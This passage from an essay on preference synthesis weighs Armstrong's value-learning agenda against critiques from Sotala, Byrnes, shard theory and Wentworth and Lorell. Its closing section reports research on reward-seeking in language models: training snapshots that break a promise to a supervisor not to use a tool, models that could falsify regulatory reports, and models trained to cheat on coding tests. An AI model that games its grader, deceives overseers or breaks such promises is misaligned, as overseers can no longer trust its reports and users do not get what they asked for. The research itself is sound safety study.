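The error is hard to find. The man in the dating example can say what he hopes for, but the cheesecake lover will offer a theory about atoms. In the therapies that Sotala draws on, getting from the stated reason to the hidden prediction takes a long guided conversation. Armstrong allows the AI to ask only short questions, which protects people from manipulation but also rules out the questions that would expose the error. The AI would have to read the prediction directly from the brain, perhaps with the much better scanner that Armstrong imagines.

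Some preferences may not rest on a prediction at all. If cheesecake gained its appeal through repeated reward, as performing did for the child musician, the brain values cheesecake highly without believing that it brings safety. An AI that looked for a false belief would find nothing to correct. To learn where the value came from, it would have to know the person's history or take the reward away and see whether the desire faded. Taking the reward away would change the person the AI was trying to describe.

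Suppose the AI finds the hidden fear. It then has to decide how much weight to give the person's conscious love of cheesecake and their unconscious wish for safety. In the agenda, this depends largely on whether the person endorses each preference. A gut-level fear that the person approves of, such as the fear of touching fire, causes little trouble. Armstrong admits that fears people disown are trickier, and that partly endorsed ones are confusing. He mentions amusement park rides, where people don't want to be paralysed by fear but don't want the ride to feel perfectly safe and bland either.

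But endorsement is a conscious judgement, and the cheesecake lover's judgement is part of the problem. They are proud of their theories and might well say that they don't want irrational fears to run their life. The AI would then give less weight to their wish for safety and leave the weight of their wish for cheesecake unchanged. If subagents use reasoning to defend their aims, as Sotala thinks, this will be common. Armstrong had acknowledged a related problem in the comments on *A theory of human values*, where he wrote of the need to avoid "ignorant-yet-confident meta-preferences".

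### Siding with the character

Steven Byrnes replied most directly to Sotala. He asked whether a model of values based only on the character is really wrong. He argued that what counts as a person's values is a normative assumption, so people get to choose it, and said that, as a character, he doesn't particularly care what the player wants. Another commenter agreed that the character could ignore the player's wants.

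This reply starts from Armstrong's premise that no fact about the brain settles what someone's preferences are. If that is true, no discovery about the player can show that Armstrong chose the wrong layer, so Sotala needs a reason that the character would accept.

Sotala offered the cheesecake case in answer to Byrnes, and it does provide such a reason. The person in the story is consciously disappointed, so even a character that doesn't care about the player has reason to learn which of its desires rest on false predictions. But this is an argument for correcting the character's preferences, which Armstrong already wants to do, and it doesn't give the player's aims any authority of their own.

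People could also learn where a desire came from and keep it. The number theorist in Wei Dai's master-slave model might discover that his interest began as a bid for status and decide that he loves the subject anyway. Byrnes would let him keep the interest, and Sotala seems to have little reason to object unless the love depends on status that never comes. In practice, they differ only over desires that would fail or that the person would drop on learning their origin.

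The commenter who dismissed the player proposed a third option, which is to look for a person's values in other people's models of their behaviour. Observers explain bizarre rationalisations by an unconscious motive, but when someone says they are hungry and eats, observers take the conscious desire at face value. An AI could likewise use whichever layer gives the simpler explanation in each case, so it wouldn't have to choose one layer for everything. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone can't distinguish sensible explanations of behaviour from absurd ones, so the AI would have to copy human habits of interpretation. It would then miss the fear behind the cheesecake if the person's friends found the theories convincing.

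### Concept extrapolation

By 2022, Armstrong had moved to a company called Aligned AI and was working on a broader problem, which he described in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Goals depend on concepts, and concepts can break down when the world changes or when an AI comes to understand it better. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept sensibly to the new situation.

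In one of Armstrong's toy examples, an AI gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". As long as the face and word match, it doesn't matter which one the reward depends on. Then the AI learns to change the writing, so the two no longer always match. Armstrong wants the AI to notice this and produce several candidates for what the reward was about, such as the faces or the words.

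Cheesecake and safety fit this pattern. If they went together in the person's past, the desire could have been for more cheesecake or for more safety, and a careful AI would keep both possibilities open before it filled the world with either. This comes closer to Sotala's concern than the 2019 agenda does, because it allows that a stated goal may stand in for something else. However, Armstrong found that the features an AI can usefully separate depend on the examples it sees, so an AI that had never observed the person eating cheesecake and feeling unsafe might not treat safety as a separate possibility.

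Choosing between candidates brings back the earlier difficulty. One method Armstrong lists relies heavily on human feedback, which consists of conscious judgements. He also leaves open whether to start with low-level values and fit them to people's meta-preferences, or to start with the meta-preferences. "Low-level" here means ordinary preferences, not the player, so both approaches draw only on the character. Armstrong told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" to reach, and that how well extrapolation works is mostly an experimental question.

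### Training on people's choices

Chatbot companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Sotala's first two premises apply at least as well here as to Armstrong's plan. The ratings are conscious choices, and they usually come without the mental model behind them, so the method lacks even the correction Armstrong would make in the dating example, and a chatbot trained on the cheesecake lover's ratings would learn to praise cheesecake.

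The conclusion is weaker, though, because ratings don't have to be final. Developers can collect new ones as people change their minds, so the ratings can reflect the player's revisions. They could also ask people to rate advice a month after following it, when any disappointment would be clear. This would catch many failed predictions without examining anyone's brain, but it wouldn't help with decisions that can't be undone.

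It would also miss a value that everyone shares and that never disappoints. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that an AI which faithfully served human preferences might be as likely to cause a disaster as to avert one. They think most approaches to alignment have to deal with evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that shows them to be defective. Like Sotala, they think the way a value came about can be a reason to distrust it. But while the cheesecake lover eventually notices that something is wrong, people who favour their own group at the expense of outsiders may get exactly what they wanted and rate it highly for the rest of their lives.

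## Whether values can be read from the lower layer instead

If conscious preferences are only strategies, an AI might ignore them and serve whatever the player wants. Sotala considers this idea in the last part of his post, but he says he is mostly confused and finds none of his candidates for the player's values satisfactory.

### Core feelings and basic needs

Some therapists think they have found a short list of things everyone tries to avoid. The NEDERA model, which Sotala cites, lists nine core feelings, including feeling alone, helpless, inadequate and worthless. The LessWrong commenter pjeby, who works with people on their self-image, finds three judgements behind lifelong low self-esteem: that one is bad, incompetent or irresponsible. Any of these judgements could have gotten an ancestor thrown out of the group, so evolution may have made people especially sensitive to them. If such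 a list were right, U_H might be very short.

Sotala's first objection is wireheading, which means triggering the reward signal directly instead of achieving what it normally tracks. The brain computes feelings, so an AI told to prevent feelings of worthlessness could suppress the signal without changing the person's life. This shows that the feelings are a bad target for an AI, but not that the player has some other target. A learning process could be aiming at the signal itself, even if most people wouldn't want an AI to help it do that.

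His other objection, which does bear on what the player wants, is that the brain also learns when to produce these feelings. Someone may feel irresponsible whenever they rest because part of their mind predicts that feeling bad will get them back to work. The feeling is then another strategy, like the conscious preferences it was supposed to explain. Avoiding bad feelings also leaves a lot of behaviour unexplained. Sotala's impression is that happy people do no less than unhappy ones, and that people free of guilt may do more than people driven by it.

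So Sotala adds positive needs. Self-determination theory, a leading psychological account of motivation, lists three: autonomy (controlling one's own behaviour), competence (mastering things that matter to one) and relatedness (belonging with other people). Perhaps the brain avoids bad feelings first and then pursues whatever it has associated with good ones, even when that is unpleasant at the time, as looking after a small child can be. Sotala thinks this also risks wireheading, and it does if "competence" means *feeling* competent. If it means being competent, an electrode couldn't meet the need, but the player would have to have some idea of what competence is.

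Sotala doubts that the player has any notion of existential risk or wireheading, or perhaps even of personal survival. Thoughts about those things belong to the character, even if the player selected them. He says that calling the player's aims "values" may make no more sense than saying a neuron values firing. Byrnes largely agrees, arguing that the older parts of the brain can dislike pain, but that fairness and flourishing exist only as learned concepts in the cortex.

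Another commenter pointed out that one can project many goals onto the player, from matching the output of a simple pattern detector to avoiding spiders to reproducing. This resembles the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour, so reading values from the lower layer still requires a normative assumption.

Sotala ends by suggesting that human values exist at "some hybrid level" with parts of both layers, if the layers can be separated at all. He doesn't say what such a value would look like, but the mental representations he described in 2016 are candidates. For the child musician, the concept of performing belongs to the character, while the worth attached to it comes from the player's learning. It would be hard to call either half alone a value. An AI would still need a way to decide which of these pairs to keep when they conflict.

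### Satisfying both layers

One reader proposed getting around the problem by giving the person pleasure and also satisfying their other preferences. The reader argued that wireheading would satisfy the player, whereas the character cares about the state of the world and its own identity.

Sotala replied that a contented player might stop revising the character. A person who moved house, for example, might never develop habits that suit the new home. The harm depends on how the AI supplies the pleasure. If the reward signal is stuck at its maximum, nothing the person does can raise it, and the brain can't learn which actions work. A pleasant background that still let the signal rise and fall might do little harm.

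He also doubted that the player wants pleasure, because people often leave reliable pleasure unused. Sotala had found techniques that he knew would make him happy, but he didn't bother with them and forgot how at least one of them worked. A friend of his can enter the jhanas, very pleasant states that some meditators learn to reach. When asked why he didn't stay there all the time, the friend said that bliss gets stale and that he would rather spend the effort on something meaningful. These are anecdotes, and some meditators do become "jhana-junkies". Effort may also explain much of this behavior, so it is poor evidence of what people would do if they could get the same pleasure by pressing a button.

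Sotala's last reply was that the player doesn't stay satisfied. Someone expects a certain job to make them happy, gets it, and after a while wants something else. Sotala mentions a speculation that the brain can represent only a limited range of value, so it resets the scale when a person nears the top. If so, an AI could never finish satisfying the player. Armstrong's U_H also has a problem here, because it records preferences at one moment, and a strong wish for promotion may be gone a year after the promotion.

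Some goals don't reset, and Lukas Gloor, who builds on Sotala's writing about subagents, describes "life goals" that detach from the needs behind them. People usually adopt a goal partly because it meets some need, such as belonging, but occasionally they come to care about the goal so much that they try to separate success at it from their reasons for adopting it. Someone who joined a campaign to make friends might carry on after losing those friends over it. Gloor adds that people can choose a life goal without expecting it to bring them the most satisfaction, as long as they feel satisfied with the decision when they make it.

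An AI that disregarded the campaign and considered only the need for friends would get such a person's values wrong. It would do better to ask whether the person would still want the goal if it stopped meeting that need, and it would have to look for the answer in the character.

### Byrnes: a learner and a teacher in one brain

Byrnes starts from the problem that Sotala's candidates failed to solve. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) supplies mostly innate rewards and instincts, and the learning subsystem builds concepts from experience. Suppose a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. According to Asterisk, much of her shame comes from a negative signal in the steering subsystem. That subsystem can't represent "colleague" or "admire", so the theory has to explain what triggers the signal.

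Byrnes proposes a set of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or flight. An assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, keeps those that help it predict the response, and weakens the rest. This connects neurons that represent a learned concept to an innate response, even though evolution could not have designed the response for that concept. For example, babies laugh when something seems slightly dangerous but they are basically safe, as in tickling. An assessor that learns to predict this response could gradually extend it to peekaboo, and eventually to jokes.

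One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. Byrnes argues that the brain rewards whole thoughts and plans, not just actions. "I'll go to the gym so that I can get ripped" can be an attractive thought now, because the appeal of getting ripped outweighs the unpleasantness of going to the gym. He therefore sees no need for one system for craving chocolate and another for pursuing higher things. A single reward function can give either the higher reward, depending on what the person is thinking. It can also reward a plan to reduce existential risk without containing any concept of existential risk.

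Some animal evidence fits this picture. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect to find detailed evolved instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches the song the bird has memorised from a tutor, and the corrections stop when the bird sings to a mate. These findings support the existence of many specialised teaching signals, but they don't show that human shame or ambition works through Thought Assessors. Asterisk concedes that the theory's details are far from validated and testing them may take very large brain-mapping projects.

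A designer of preference synthesis who followed Byrnes would measure the innate signals first. Byrnes hopes to write down the algorithm behind each emotion circuit, and thinks this could help people trying to pin down human values. If the circuits are similar in everyone, researchers would need to do this only once, but they would also have to measure what each person's assessors have learned, because people with the same instincts but different lives want different things.

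The neuroscience and AI researcher Beren Millidge would treat that second step as the more important one. He argues that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language and culture, and that innate drives are only loosely connected to them. On his view, a perfect map of the hypothalamus would reveal little about why someone believes in press freedom. Armstrong would get better data from Byrnes's theory but would still have to choose what counts as a value.

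### Shard theory: values as traces of past reward

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner borrow much of Byrnes's neuroscience but look for values in "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards created and that certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Later, when the friend is nearby, the resulting "friendship-shard" pushes the person towards spending time with the friend.

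When several shards are active, they in effect bid for plans. A child's juice shard favours plans that the child expects to lead to juice. This gives a simple explanation of why people refuse to wirehead. Someone offered an electrode judges the offer with the shards they already have. Reward shaped their friendship shard, but that shard favours seeing the friend rather than getting reward, and the electrode doesn't lead to the friend. The refusal could be fragile, though, because using the electrode once would strengthen whatever thoughts led to using it.

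One LessWrong commenter took a similar idea further, arguing that because the brain slowly prunes unused circuits, the ones that last tend to be those that steer people into using them. Existing values would then steer people away from wireheading, because it would make those values useless. Others were not convinced. One replied that a learner that only wanted pleasure might refuse too, since wireheading leaves a person weak and could mean losing more pleasure later. That is a good reply, and it means that ordinary reluctance to wirehead can't show which explanation is right. The two explanations predict different choices only when the electrode is known to be safe and permanent. A far-sighted pleasure seeker would accept it, but someone governed by a friendship shard might not.

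The overview *Shard Theory* says the research aims to explain how a learner's values depend on which rewards it received and when. A designer would therefore want to know a person's history of rewards, and would test their preferences in many situations. Armstrong's short questions could miss an influence that appears only when a friend is in trouble.

Critics object that values are partly heritable. Twin studies find that even political attitudes are, though no gene can contain the concept of a political party. Defenders answer that mathematical ability is heritable too, even though evolution did not build in mathematics. Genes could affect how well a brain region learns, or how rewarding certain experiences are.

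The complaint that the theory rules out too little is harder to answer. One of its defenders conceded that shards depend so sensitively on personal history that many arrangements of values would be compatible with the theory. He thought critics should attack its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't learn through reinforcement. Another open question is how a collection of shards becomes a person with coherent aims. Some defenders expect shards to bargain until they settle on something like a utility function. In that case the mind would be doing its own preference synthesis, and an AI that synthesized the person's preferences before the bargaining was finished might get a different result.

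### Wentworth and Lorell: reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also write on LessWrong, suggest that people don't fully know their own values and that people treat reward as evidence about those values, much as they treat sight as evidence about the room they are in. This fits how people talk, since someone who takes up painting and finds it dull will often say "I was wrong about what I wanted" rather than "my values have changed".

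Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she values painting. She believes an afternoon of it would feel good with probability 0.8 if she does, and 0.4 if she doesn't. She tries it and it feels good. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the probability rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

If she knows that an electrode will make the afternoon feel good whatever she values, both probabilities are 1 and her estimate stays at 0.5. She can discount the pleasure as she would discount pictures from a camera that someone had tampered with. So the theory explains why a person might enjoy wireheading without concluding that they value it.

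A designer would measure what people believe about their own values and how experience changes those beliefs. The result would be a set of probabilities that could change with new evidence, instead of Armstrong's fixed weights. In the cheesecake case, the disappointment would count as evidence that cheesecake was never what the person valued.

Evidence has to be about something, as what we see in a room is about a room that exists whether or not anyone looks at it. Armstrong holds that many questions about a person's values have no answer yet. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist, though readers can still learn about him and be wrong about him. The comparison works as long as the books contain the answer. When they don't, readers have to make something up, and Armstrong designed U_H largely for questions about values that have no existing answer either.

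### An experiment on trained models

Shard theory implies that a learner shaped by reward needn't end up wanting reward. Researchers can't test this by changing what a person believes their brain rewards, but they can run a similar test on language models. Developers often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that wants to do what its users ask and a model that wants a high score will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users ask for.

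In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe conflicting preferences because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing.

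The team applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models favored the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the preference changed comparatively little.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, which it needs to finish its task. The documents describe a grader that rewards finishing at any cost and a leadership that wants honesty, or the other way round. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise:

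| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. It hardly changed its behaviour after reading that the grader rewards finishing, but became mostly honest after reading that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap.

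The team checked the method on two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other, which matched Redwood's impression that the first had learned to cheat more thoroughly. The method did less well on a model the team had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the model had moved towards users compared with the original.

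Training on reward can produce a learner that acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded, though this isn't inevitable. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. The result counts against a simple version of shard theory in which reward produces only habits. A fuller version could explain it by adding a shard for pleasing graders that is active mainly on tasks resembling training. That would agree with the researchers' view that reward-seeking depends on context, but it also shows how easily shard theory can be adjusted to fit a result.

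The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The test also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The late model was trying to please its grader, not to take control of the score, so its behavior isn't wireheading.

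These models can read about graders, and they do better in training if they correctly guess what graders reward. Most people, by contrast, have never thought about what their brainstem rewards, so they have had much less opportunity to learn to aim at it.
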